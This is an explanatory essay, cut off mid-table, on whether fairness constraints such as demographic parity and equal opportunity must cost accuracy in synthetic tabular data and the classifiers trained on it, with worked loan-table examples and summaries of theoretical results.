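# Fairness and utility in synthetic tabular data: can both be optimised at once?

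## What is being balanced: group fairness, usefulness and synthetic tables

A synthetic table is a set of artificial records that a computer program, called a generator, produces to stand in for real ones. A row may look like a borrower's record, with an age, an income and whether the loan was repaid, but the borrower need not exist. The generator estimates from a real table how often the values in its columns occur together, then draws new rows from that estimate. Some designers also want their generators to remove differences between demographic groups, such as a higher share of good borrowers among men than among women. Removing these differences is a deliberate departure from the original table. Researchers still disagree about how much usefulness the synthetic table loses as a result, and whether it has to lose any.

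### Why organisations make synthetic tables

Synthetic tables are usually made to protect privacy. A hospital or a bank often cannot share its records with outsiders, and *Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) describes synthetic tables as a way to let others analyse the data at a lower risk of disclosure. Making the rows artificial is not enough to protect people, because a generator can memorise rows from its training data, and an attacker may then work out who was in the original table. Some generators therefore meet a standard called differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can change what the generator releases. Altering one record may multiply the probability of any given output by at most e^ε, where the designer chooses ε. This factor is about 1.05 at ε = 0.05 but about 22,000 at ε = 10, which is a very weak guarantee. Generators usually meet the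 limit by adding noise, which can hurt small groups more than large ones.

Other developers need more data. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that real data is expensive and increasingly scarce, which leads developers to generate data, including tables, with large language models.

A bank may also want to correct bias in its past lending decisions. If its loan officers used to turn away good applicants from one group, a faithful copy of their decisions reproduces that pattern, and a model trained on the copy can learn it. Angelozzi and Arcolezi warn that synthetic data can even amplify such biases.

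### Two meanings of usefulness

Fidelity is how closely the distribution of the synthetic table matches that of the real one. Analysts can check it by comparing single columns, such as the spread of ages in both tables, or by comparing correlations between pairs of columns. They can also train a classifier to tell real rows from synthetic ones. The closer its accuracy is to chance, the higher the fidelity. The KL divergence is a common way to compare whole distributions. For a real distribution P and a synthetic distribution Q, it is the sum, over all possible rows x, of P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)), and it is zero when the two are identical.

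Predictive utility is how well a model trained on the data predicts the outcome for real people. The usual test is to train a model on synthetic data and score it on real data. Using real test rows matters because learning the generator's mistakes would raise a model's score on synthetic ones. Angelozzi and Arcolezi, for example, give the generator 60% of a real table, train a classifier on the synthetic rows it produces, and score the classifier on another 20% of the real rows, which neither the generator nor the classifier has seen. They use the remaining 20% to tune some of the fairness methods. They repeat everything with 20 random seeds because the noise, sampling and training vary from run to run.

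Zhang and colleagues list separate metrics for fidelity and for utility, which makes sense because synthetic data can do well on one and badly on the other. If a generator garbles a column that has no bearing on repayment, the data lose fidelity but remain almost as useful to a lender. A generator can also reproduce each column perfectly but scramble the link between income and repayment. Its output will pass a column-by-column check, but a model trained on it will be close to useless.

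### A loan table with two groups

To illustrate the fairness criteria, suppose a bank has records of 2,000 borrowers, 1,000 in group a and 1,000 in group b. In group a 600 repaid, and in group b 400 did. The protected attribute, A, is the column that records group membership. The outcome, Y, is 1 for a borrower who repaid and 0 for one who did not. A group's base rate, P(Y = 1 | A), is the share of its members with the positive outcome, which is 0.60 for group a and 0.40 for group b. A model's prediction is Ŷ, and the bank lends when Ŷ = 1.

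A perfect predictor, for which Ŷ = Y for every applicant, would approve the 1,000 people who will repay and nobody else. Whether it counts as fair depends on the criterion.

Demographic parity requires positive predictions to be equally frequent in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

The parity gap is the absolute difference between the two sides. For the perfect predictor it is |0.60 − 0.40| = 0.20, so this predictor violates demographic parity. The same criterion applies to a table without a model if the label Y replaces Ŷ, and the bank's records also have a parity gap of 0.20. Some researchers write the condition with mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable tells you about another. Parity holds exactly when the mutual information between Ŷ and A is zero.

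Equal opportunity looks only at people with the positive outcome, and asks that the model find them at the same rate in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

The perfect predictor approves 600 of 600 repayers in group a and 400 of 400 in group b. Both rates are 1 and it passes. Equalised odds adds the same demand for people with the negative outcome, so that false positive rates match as well as true positive rates:

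P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

The perfect predictor rejects all 400 defaulters in group a and all 600 in group b, so it also passes this test. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) presents this as a merit of equalised odds, because a criterion that always accepts a predictor with Ŷ = Y fits the aim of building accurate classifiers. This is a merit only if the recorded outcomes are a good standard, which is disputed.

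Imperfect models cannot escape the choice between the criteria either. A group's approval rate is its base rate times the true positive rate, plus the rest of the group times the false positive rate. If a model satisfies equalised odds, both of those rates are the same for a and b, and subtracting one group's approval rate from the other's leaves

parity gap = |true positive rate − false positive rate| × 0.20

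With a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, the bank approves 56% of group a and 44% of group b, a gap of 12 points. The gap closes only when the true and false positive rates are equal, which means the model approves defaulters as readily as repayers. So when base rates are unequal, a model that has learned anything about repayment can satisfy demographic parity or equalised odds, but not both. Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2022), in *Through the Data Management Lens*, count 34 notions of fairness and note that most are incompatible with one another.

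### The 80% rule

Parity can also be measured as a ratio, the lower approval rate divided by the higher. On the loan table, the perfect predictor's ratio is 0.40/0.60, or 67%. The ratio comes from hiring guidelines that US agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, which appear in the regulations of the federal commission on job discrimination (EEOC, 2024), enforcers generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) gives the example of a benefit that goes to 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants. The ratio is 74%, so the practice fails the four-fifths test.

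The four-fifths rule is more flexible than it looks in code. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, a larger one may not count if the numbers are small, and an employer can defend a test by showing that it is valid for the job. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) nonetheless turned a generalised 80% rule into a formal definition of disparate impact, the legal term for a neutral-looking practice that falls harder on one group. It also set the task of repairing a dataset so that it is guaranteed to be free of disparate impact, which is much the same aim as in work on fair generators. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) objects to treating the ratio as if it were the legal doctrine.

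The disparate-impact doctrine has lost much of its official backing in the United States. In April 2026, the federal consumer finance bureau finalised a rule ending its use of disparate impact in credit cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). In June, the Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. The EEOC planned to rescind parts of the 1978 text, with final action projected for November 2026, but the National Law Review had not reported a final rule. Researchers still use the 0.80 threshold. For example, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (August 2026) treats any lower ratio as a failure.

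The ratio and the gap between two groups' rates can suggest different levels of unfairness. If a lender approves 2% of one group and 1% of the other, the gap is only one percentage point, but the ratio is 50%.

### Where fairness can enter

A designer can change the data, the training or the model's outputs. Changes to the data are made before any model learns from the table. Reweighing, one of the simplest methods, makes some rows count for more than others. On the loan table, each repayer in group b would count as 1.25 people and each defaulter as about 0.83, which brings the weighted totals to 500 and 500. Swapping the two weights for group a gives the same totals there, so the parity gap in the labels disappears.

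During training, the designer changes what the model optimises. Angelozzi and Arcolezi write one version as the weighted sum L + λΩ, where L is the prediction loss, Ω measures unfairness and λ sets the weight given to unfairness. The alternative is to minimise L alone while keeping unfairness below a fixed tolerance.

Methods that act on outputs change a model's decisions without changing the table or the model. Reject option classification, for example, flips decisions near the cut-off, where predictions are least certain, when doing so narrows the difference between groups.

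A fair generator can produce synthetic data with parity in the labels, but this does not guarantee parity in the predictions of a model trained on that data. When the model is applied to real applicants, it may still approve those in group a more often if they have higher incomes on average.

### The tables that experiments use

Three public tables recur in this research, and all have faults that affect the results. Adult, from the 1994 US census, is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. That threshold is arbitrary, and relatively few of the women in the table exceed it, so the measured gap between men and women depends partly on where it is set. In a newer census table, Angelozzi and Arcolezi set the threshold at the median, about $38,000. COMPAS, named after a risk-scoring system in US courts, is used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, but it relies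 on arrest records, and police watch some populations more closely than others. German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants from the 1970s, which is few for comparing groups, and its column for sex and marital status gives some men and women the same code.

Size is also a problem for COMPAS. After Angelozzi and Arcolezi's cleaning, Adult has 47,621 people and COMPAS only 5,050, so a 20% test set from COMPAS has about 1,000 defendants.

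COMPAS also shows why overall accuracy is a poor guide to fairness. Islam and colleagues recount that the system was about equally accurate for black and white defendants, at 67% and 69%. Yet it wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk about twice as often as white defendants, and wrongly rated white reoffenders as low-risk almost twice as often as black reoffenders. Equalised odds detects this disparity because it compares error rates between groups.

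### Comparing options: the Pareto front

With two aims, there is usually no single best option. Analysts can discard any option that is worse than another on one aim and no better on the other. The remaining options form the Pareto front, where neither fairness nor utility can improve without the other getting worse. Here are five lending policies for the example, assuming the bank knows who will repay.

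| Policy | Approved in a | Approved in b | Accuracy | Parity gap | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lend to every repayer and no one else | 600 | 400 | 100% | 20 points | Yes |
| Decline 50 repayers in a, accept 50 defaulters in b | 550 | 450 | 95% | 10 points | Yes |
| Decline 100 repayers in a, accept 100 defaulters in b | 500 | 500 | 90% | 0 | Yes |
| Decline 200 repayers in a, change nothing in b | 400 | 400 | 90% | 0 | Yes |
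| Toss a coin for each applicant | about 500 | about 500 | about 50% | about 0 | No |

The coin toss can be ruled out because two other policies match its parity at far higher accuracy. Those two have the same accuracy and parity gap but affect the groups very differently. One gives group b 100 more loans. The other gives group a 200 fewer loans and group b no extra ones. Philosophers call this levelling down, which means reaching equality by making results worse for the better-off without improving them for the worse-off.

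Experiments with generators produce the same kind of chart, with one point for each method and setting, so the front covers only the options that someone tried. No real lender has a perfect predictor, so a better method can sometimes improve accuracy and parity together. That alone does not refute a trade-off, because the earlier method may have left room to improve both.

### Where researchers disagree

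Some argue that parity must reduce accuracy whenever base rates differ between groups, because the two conflict mathematically. Critics reply that the loss comes from scoring against biased records and could vanish if the test labels were sound. A more empirical view is that the loss, whatever its source, is small on the tables people actually use. Designers of fairness-aware generators maintain that one training objective can serve both fairness and usefulness. Others would keep the synthetic table faithful to the original data and leave fairness to whoever trains or deploys a model on it. The combined objective is also open to doubt, because a weighted sum may miss good trade-offs on the Pareto front, and a generator may raise its total by improving one score without improving what that score is meant to measure.

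## The view that parity must cost accuracy when base rates differ

In the loan table, even a lender who knew who would repay would have to make 200 mistakes to approve both groups at the same rate. Some theorists treat this arithmetic as the basic fact about fairness and usefulness. They argue that when base rates differ, parity forces errors that no improvement in the model or its training data can prevent. Their proofs are sound but easy to over-interpret, especially as evidence of how much accuracy a lender with an ordinary, imperfect model would lose.

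### Why the errors add up to at least the base-rate gap

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved the standard result. If a predictor satisfies demographic parity, then

error rate in a + error rate in b ≥ |base rate of a − base rate of b|

The proof starts with a single group. With no mistakes, the approval rate would equal the base rate. Each wrongly approved defaulter raises the approval rate by one person and each wrongly declined repayer lowers it by one, so the two rates cannot differ by more than the error rate:

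|P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Y = 1 | A = a)| ≤ P(Ŷ ≠ Y | A = a)

The same holds for group b. Parity gives both groups the same approval rate, r. On the loan table, the error rate must be at least |0.60 − r| in group a and at least |r − 0.40| in group b. By the triangle inequality, the two error rates add up to at least |0.60 − 0.40| = 0.20, whatever r is.

The two lending policies that reached parity at 90% accuracy both attain this minimum. One has a 10% error rate in each group. The other, which levels down, has an error rate of 20% in group a and 0% in group b. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either policy, but it implies that at least one group has an error rate of half the base-rate gap or more.

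The proof does not depend on how the predictor was built, so it applies to a model trained on synthetic rows as well as one trained on real records, as long as the analyst measures parity and errors on the same real people. A fair generator therefore cannot bring a model's error below the bound.

The theorem adds the two groups' error rates without weighting them by group size. If group b made up a tenth of applicants, a lender with perfect knowledge could keep its decisions for group a unchanged and approve 60% of group b. The error rate in group b would be 20%, but overall accuracy would be 98%.

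Zhao and Gordon also cover approximate parity, where the two error rates add up to at least the base-rate gap minus the parity gap. Tolerating a parity gap of 5 points on the loan table therefore lowers the minimum total from 20% to 15%. *FairSplit* (2026), which proposes a method for fair classification, points out that this minimum turns negative once the parity gap exceeds the base-rate gap, so it no longer constrains the error rates.

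### Total error and extra error

The theorem bounds total error, but a designer usually wants to know how many more mistakes a model will make because of parity. Zhao and Gordon's own experiment on the Adult dataset shows how different total error and the error added by parity can be.

In their version of the dataset, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have the higher income, a base-rate gap of 19.7 points. They trained a neural network to predict income, then retrained it against an adversary, a second network trained to predict each person's sex from the first network's internal features. The more weight they gave the adversary, the more information about sex the income network had to remove from those features. The last column of the table below shows their bound applied to each result.

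| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Men's plus women's error rates | Parity gap | Minimum sum under the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 points | 0.8% |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 points | 8.4% |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 points | 16.5% |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 points | 16.9% |

Before any attempt at fairness, the two error rates already summed to 27.5%, well above the 19.7% minimum that exact parity requires. So the theorem alone does not imply that this network had to lose accuracy. It did lose some, but at a weight of 5 most of the parity gap was gone and overall error had risen by only 0.9 points.

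Most of the jump in error at a weight of 50 came from the training method, not from strict parity. If the user may consider a person's sex when making the decision, the gap left by the network trained at a weight of 5 could be closed by changing its predictions for another 3.2% of women. Women are about a third of the table, so this would add at most about one point to the overall error, bringing it to no more than 17.7%. The network trained at a weight of 50 had an error of 20.1% and still had a gap.

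### The most accurate rule under a fairness penalty

To separate the unavoidable loss from the losses that a method adds, one needs to know the best possible classifier. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, worked out its form for a designer who adds a fairness penalty to the error. Let η(x) be the probability that an applicant with features x repays, and η_A(x) the probability that such an applicant belongs to group a. The best classifier predicts positive when

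η(x) − c − λ(η_A(x) − c̄) > 0

Here c is the ordinary cut-off, which is 0.5 if the lender considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, and λ is the weight on fairness. The constant c̄ depends on the fairness measure, and for the parity gap it is group a's share of all applicants.

The rule makes sense if one considers applicants one at a time. Approving someone improves the expected result in proportion to η(x) − c. It also raises group a's approval rate relative to group b's if the person is more likely than the average applicant to be in group a, and lowers it if they are less likely. Both effects add up across applicants, so the lender can decide each case separately.

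Suppose the groups are equally large and λ is 0.2. Given their features, an applicant has a 0.55 chance of repaying and a 0.9 chance of belonging to group a. The score is 0.55 − 0.5 − 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = −0.03, so the lender declines. If the features were unrelated to group, the chance of belonging to group a would be 0.5, the score would be 0.05, and the lender would approve. When the lender knows the group, η_A(x) is always 1 or 0, and the rule becomes a repayment-probability threshold of 0.6 for group a and 0.4 for group b.

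Menon and Williamson trained one model to predict the outcome and another to predict the group, then used the formula to combine them. Changing λ requires no retraining. On German Credit, with age over 25 as the protected attribute, the method was generally competitive with an earlier one that builds the fairness constraint into training.

A lender may find it easier to choose a tolerable parity gap than a value of λ. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, gave the thresholds in those terms. If w_a and w_b are the groups' shares of all applicants, and group a has the higher approval rate, then

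threshold for a = 1/2 + t/(2w_a)

threshold for b = 1/2 − t/(2w_b)

where t is just large enough to bring the gap down to the chosen limit. If the ordinary rule already meets the limit, t is zero and nothing changes. The group's fuller treatment, *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024), proves the same for a wider class of fairness measures.

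Because the shares are in the denominators, the smaller group's threshold moves further. Shifting a small group's approval rate by one point changes fewer decisions, so closing the gap there reduces overall accuracy less. The accuracy loss therefore falls mainly on the small group.

### A worked example

Suppose the bank has a model that gives each applicant's true repayment probability. The two groups are equally large. The probabilities are spread evenly between 0.2 and 1 in group a and between 0 and 0.8 in group b, so the base rates are 0.6 and 0.4, as before.

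With one threshold of 0.5, the bank approves 62.5% of group a and 37.5% of group b, and 71.25% of its decisions are right in each group. The parity gap of 25 points is larger than the base-rate gap of 20 because a threshold turns small differences in probability into different decisions. Zhao and Gordon's minimum error under approximate parity is therefore negative here.

Thresholds of 0.6 for group a and 0.4 for group b bring both approval rates to 50%. Of 1,000 applicants in group a, the bank now declines 125 with repayment probabilities between 0.5 and 0.6 whom it would otherwise have approved. On average, about 69 of them would have repaid and 56 would have defaulted, so declining them adds a net 12.5 mistakes. In group b, the bank approves 125 more applicants per 1,000, which adds the same number of mistakes. Exact parity therefore lowers accuracy by 1.25 points, to 70%.

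Thresholds of 0.55 and 0.45 cut the gap to 12.5 points and leave accuracy at about 70.9%. This removes half the gap for a quarter of the accuracy loss that full parity requires, about 0.3 points. The loss is small because the bank first changes its decisions on the applicants closest to 0.5, about whom it was least certain, and only later on those about whom it was more confident. More generally, Menon and Williamson proved that, for measures such as the parity gap, the curve of accuracy loss against fairness is convex, so each further step towards parity reduces accuracy by at least as much as the one before.

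The accuracy loss also depends on group sizes. If group a were 80% of applicants and nothing else changed, the best thresholds for exact parity would be 0.54 for group a and 0.34 for group b, with 57.5% of each group approved. Overall accuracy would fall by only 0.8 points, but accuracy in group b would fall by 3.2 points.

### What the cost depends on

Menon and Williamson have a general formula for the loss. Each applicant whose decision the fairness penalty reverses contributes |η(x) − c|, the distance between their repayment probability and the ordinary cut-off. Everyone else contributes nothing. (With c at 0.5, the loss in accuracy is twice this amount. Reversing the decision for someone with a 0.55 chance of repaying lowers the chance of being right from 0.55 to 0.45.)

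They trace this to how closely the outcome and the group align. If nearly all likely repayers are likely members of group a, the features that predict repayment also predict the group, and closing the gap means reversing many confident decisions. If there are many likely repayers in group b and many likely defaulters in group a, the best unconstrained rule is already fairly even between the groups. Their measure of misalignment counts these applicants, whose η(x) and η_A(x) lie on opposite sides of their cut-offs, and weights each by |η_A(x) − c̄|. After a correction for how well the features can separate the groups, this gives the amount of fairness that can be achieved without losing accuracy.

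Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, derived the exact minimum error under parity for any number of groups and outcome classes. With two outcomes, one can find it by ranking the applicants in each group by repayment probability, approving the same top share of each group, and choosing the share that gives the fewest expected mistakes. The error that parity adds is this minimum minus the error of the best unconstrained rule. When the outcome is perfectly predictable, the unconstrained error is zero, so parity adds all of the error. Zhao and Gordon's theorem describes the added error in that case. In other cases it can be far off, as four hypothetical lenders show. Each has two equally large groups with base rates of 60% and 40%.

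| What the lender can tell | Best accuracy | Parity gap | Best accuracy at parity | Cost of parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly who will repay | 100% | 20 points | 90% | 10 points |
| Probabilities spread over 0.2 to 1 in a, 0 to 0.8 in b | 71.25% | 25 points | 70% | 1.25 points |
| Half of a at 0.9 and half at 0.3; half of b at 0.7 and half at 0.1 | 80% | 0 | 80% | 0 |
| Only which group someone is in | 60% | 100 points | 50% | 10 points |

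The first two rows suggest that parity reduces accuracy more when the predictor is better. A lender who is unsure about many people can close the gap by changing decisions that were little better than guesses, but a lender who is certain about everyone has no such decisions to change. This is a useful rule of thumb, but the lender in the last row is an exception. It predicts worst and still loses 10 points of accuracy, because group membership is the only information it has.

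In the third row, parity doesn't lower accuracy even though the base rates differ, because half of each group is above the threshold. So the strongest form of the view, that parity always lowers accuracy when base rates differ, is false for imperfect predictors. Parity can also lower accuracy when base rates are equal. If everyone in group a has a 0.6 chance of repaying, while half of group b has a 0.9 chance and half has a 0.3 chance, both base rates are 60%. But the most accurate rule approves all of group a and only half of group b, and equalising the approval rates lowers accuracy by 5 points.

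On real tables nobody knows the true probabilities, so analysts must estimate the limit. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, do this using only each person's group and estimated probability of the positive outcome. They compared the estimated limit with the results of several fairness methods on simulated data, an image dataset and Adult. Nearly all of the methods made more errors than the limit requires. Many did so even when fairness imposed no constraint, which suggests that some of the losses reported for these methods have little to do with fairness. For Adult, though, the probabilities came from a logistic regression, and a better model could lower the estimated limit.

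### More than two groups

A bank may have to consider sex and race together. Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, extended the threshold rule to this case. They treat every combination as a separate group, so two sexes and two racial categories make four groups, and they compare each group with the whole population. The best classifier still starts from η(x) − c, but the correction is now a weighted sum of the probabilities that the applicant belongs to each combination of group and outcome. If the lender knows the groups, the rule again reduces to one threshold per group. The result applies to disparities measured as differences or ratios, and to equal opportunity and equalised odds as well.

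The formula is harder to use with more groups because each has fewer people. Yang and colleagues found that withholding the protected attributes at prediction time mattered more on COMPAS than on Adult. They attribute this to COMPAS being the smaller table, which makes the probabilities hard to estimate. Xian and colleagues found that some disparity remained after their correction with five racial categories and five income bands, and they suspect that they had too little data.

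### Features that carry no trace of the group

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that if base rates differ, and features have the same distribution in both groups, both overall and within each outcome, then the features carry no predictive signal. A strong version of fair representation learning is therefore impossible. That approach aims to remove information about the group from the data, so that any model trained on it should be fair without further work. Some designers hope to avoid thresholds altogether this way, and the aim is also attractive for a fair generator.

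A single yes-or-no feature is enough to see why. Suppose that 80% of repayers and 50% of defaulters have a steady job, in both groups alike. Group a has more repayers, so the feature is more common there: 68% of group a has a steady job, against 62% of group b. The difference is

0.06 = (0.60 − 0.40) × (0.80 − 0.50)

The first bracket is the base-rate gap, and the second is the feature's predictive signal. Steady jobs are equally common in both groups overall only if the product is zero. Because the base rates differ, the signal must then be zero. The same arithmetic makes demographic parity conflict with equalised odds, but here it applies to the training data. A designer can still keep some signal by removing only the overall difference or only the differences within each outcome.

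Matsui Smola and Smola also worked out what partial fairness allows:

unfairness ≥ base-rate gap × predictive signal

For yes-or-no decisions, the signal is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Unfairness is the parity gap plus the larger of the two differences between groups in those rates. On the loan table, a signal of 60 points requires at least 12 points of unfairness. This minimum rises in a straight line with the signal, and decision rules can achieve it at every level up to the largest signal possible under equalised odds. Beyond that level, the minimum stops following the line and its curve depends on the data.

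Three kinds of fair-feature method were tested on Adult, COMPAS and newer census data from California. All the results stayed within the bound, but most fell well short of it, so these methods lost more signal than necessary. Partly randomised group thresholds, calculated directly, followed the line closely until the front began to bend.

Predictive signal and accuracy can move in opposite directions. In the worked example, replacing the single threshold of 0.5 with thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4 lowers accuracy by 1.25 points but raises the signal in each group from 39.1 to 41.7 points. This can happen because the signal gives repayers and defaulters equal weight within each group, whereas accuracy gives more weight to whichever is more numerous. A designer who measures usefulness by signal would therefore find that parity increases usefulness here. The new thresholds still leave 8.3 points of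 unfairness, the minimum for that much signal, and all of it is now in the error rates.

### Equal opportunity

Zhao and Gordon's theorem applies to demographic parity. A perfect predictor already satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds, so no similar bound can hold for them. In *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) show that under equalised odds the parity gap is at most the base-rate gap, and the lower bound on the two error rates falls to zero. But an imperfect predictor may still have to give up accuracy to satisfy equal opportunity or equalised odds.

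In the worked example, a single threshold of 0.5 approves 78% of the repayers in group a and 61% of those in group b. Thresholds of 0.6 for group a and 0.4 for group b reverse the gap, approving 67% and 75%. The most accurate thresholds that satisfy equal opportunity are about 0.56 and 0.43, which approve 71% of repayers in each group. They lower accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points, half the loss under parity, and leave a parity gap of about 8 points. The equal-opportunity correction multiplies the repayment probability, whereas the parity correction adds to or subtracts from it.

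No theorem of this kind gives a single figure for the loss of accuracy under equal opportunity. The loss depends on how the probabilities are distributed in each group, and it can be zero. For equalised odds, Matsui Smola and Smola found that the group whose outcomes were harder to predict lost no signal under the strictest version, on every one of 30 random splits of their three datasets. The whole loss fell on the easier group, which was levelled down in terms of signal because its decisions had to become less informative to match.

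The exact results for known groups also assume that the lender is allowed to treat two people with the same repayment probability differently because of their group. A lender who is not allowed to do so has to use Menon and Williamson's general rule, with the group estimated from other features, and can do no better than a lender who knows the group. In every theorem here, a decision is a mistake when it disagrees with the recorded outcome. If the records are biased, some decisions counted as mistakes may be correcting that bias.

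## The view that the trade-off comes from measuring against biased data

Suppose 600 of group b's 1,000 members repaid, the same as in group a, but the bank's staff recorded 200 of those 600 as defaulters in the loan table. Here is how a lender who copies the records compares with one who somehow knows who really repaid.

| Lending policy | Accuracy on the records | True accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
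| Approve every repayer on the records | 100% | 90% | 20 points |
| Approve everyone who really repaid | 90% | 100% | 0 |

The fair lender loses the 10 points that the base-rate theorem requires when it is measured against the records, but loses nothing when it is measured against the truth. Researchers who hold this view think that many reported trade-offs arise in the same way. If the recorded labels or features understate one group, a model that repeats the error scores higher on those records, and a fair model looks worse than it is. These researchers accept the theorem but doubt that the recorded base rates are the right ones to use in it.

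### Simulations in which the truth is known

Nobody has the correct labels for a table like COMPAS, so Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, simulated data in which the true label had no connection with the protected attribute, then corrupted the labels by varying amounts. They trained an ordinary classifier and three fairness methods on the corrupted labels and measured accuracy against both the corrupted and the true labels. The fairer classifiers sometimes showed the usual loss of accuracy on the corrupted labels, but they were more accurate than the ordinary classifier on the true labels, and their lead grew as the corruption increased.

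This may look circular, because the simulated truth was fair to begin with. Wick and colleagues correctly reply that fairness alone doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a random classifier is also fair. But the benefit does depend on the truth being fair, as their test on COMPAS shows. They treated the recorded reoffending as the truth and added bias to it. Fairness improved accuracy on the original labels when they first removed rows until the base rates matched. With unequal base rates, it reduced accuracy when the added bias was small and helped only once the bias was large.

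*ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark of fairness methods, also provides some evidence from labels that were not simulated. It includes a school-performance dataset with both biased and unbiased labels. Models trained on the biased labels showed the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy when tested on biased labels, but when they were tested on unbiased labels, accuracy rose with fairness. The methods that did best on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones. This is a single dataset, but it suggests that the standard practice of ranking fairness methods on biased labels can favour the wrong ones.

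### When a fairness constraint recovers the best classifier

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that a fairness constraint can undo certain biases even for a lender who cares only about accuracy. They model two kinds of error in the data on group b. Repayers can be missing, because each stays in the table only with probability β₊, and those who remain can be mislabelled as defaulters, each with probability ν. In the general version, defaulters can also be missing, and each stays with probability β₋.

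Mislabelling can lead a model to reject an entire group. Suppose the best possible classifier is right about 80% of people, and staff record 40% of group b's repayers as defaulters. Of the group b applicants this classifier would approve, 80% really repay, but the table shows only 48% repaying. A model that minimises errors on the table will therefore reject all of group b.

Equal opportunity prevents the model from rejecting every repayer in group b if group a is large enough. The model would have to reject every repayer in group a as well, and because the records for group a are sound, that would add many errors. The bias removes or relabels repayers regardless of their features, so the best classifier approves the same share of recorded repayers as before and still satisfies equal opportunity on the biased table.

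If r is group b's share of the population and η the best classifier's error rate, the model recovers the best classifier when

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The first line rules out rejecting everyone, and the second rules out approving everyone. If group b is at most a third of the population and the best classifier errs on fewer than a quarter of people, both lines hold for any amount of either bias, short of losing or mislabelling everyone. The proof also assumes unlimited data and that the best classifier approves the same share of each group and has the same error rate on each, so the true base rates are equal. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Mohit Sharma, 2023) extended the result to arbitrary data distributions and classes of model, though the most accurate classifier must still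 be fair on the true data.

Blum and Stangl also compared other corrections. Their results, where "yes" for the two constraints is subject to conditions like those above, are:

| Correction | Repayers missing | Repayers mislabelled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equalised odds | Yes | No | No |
| Reweighting group b | Yes | Yes | No |
| Demographic parity | No | No (disputed) | No |

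Equalised odds fails under mislabelling because approving a mislabelled repayer counts as a false positive, and group a has no such cases to match.

The entry for demographic parity under mislabelling appears to be a mistake. Changing labels doesn't change anyone's features, so the best classifier still approves equal shares of both groups. Working through their model shows that parity recovers this classifier under the same condition as equal opportunity does. Favier, Calders and colleagues (*How to be fair?*, 2024) likewise find that when only the labels are biased and the true base rates are equal, minimising the parity gap leads towards the fair distribution. This matters for synthetic data because many fair generators aim for parity.

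The assumption that bias doesn't depend on features is harder to defend. Suppose staff recorded every group b borrower in one district as not having repaid. A model that rejects those borrowers agrees with the records and approves the same share of recorded repayers in each group, so it satisfies equal opportunity when checked on the records. The copying lender at the start of this section has the same problem, because it approves all recorded repayers in both groups but only 400 of the 600 people in group b who really repaid.

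*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes this as a "biased ruler effect", in which corrupted labels hide the bias that a fairness metric should detect. In one of its tests on face images, heavier corruption reduced the measured gap between groups from 11.4 to 10.0 points, while the true gap grew from 5.5 to 17.0.

### When one group's features are less informative

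Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, trace the problem to the features. They distinguish a person's true ability from the recorded features used to represent it, such as a test score. The labels are correct and half of each group is qualified, so the base rates are equal. But the features are a noisier record of ability for the disadvantaged group, which makes its qualified and unqualified members harder to tell apart.

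They measure how easily a classifier can separate the two with Chernoff information. If P₀ is the distribution of features among unqualified people and P₁ the distribution among qualified people, it is

C = −min log Σ P₀(x)^(1−u) P₁(x)^u

where the sum runs over all feature values x and the minimum over u between 0 and 1. The less the distributions overlap, the larger C is, and the best classifier's error rate is at most e^(−C).

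In their example the only feature is an exam score, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Unqualified people average 0 in group a and 1 in group b, and qualified people average 4 in both. For curves like these, C is the squared distance between the averages divided by 8, which gives 2 for group a and 9/8 for group b. The most accurate cut-off is halfway between the averages, at 2 for group a and 2.5 for group b. (The paper prints 1.5 for group b, which must be a slip.) The error rates follow from the curves:

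| Group and cut-off | Qualified people rejected | Unqualified people accepted | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
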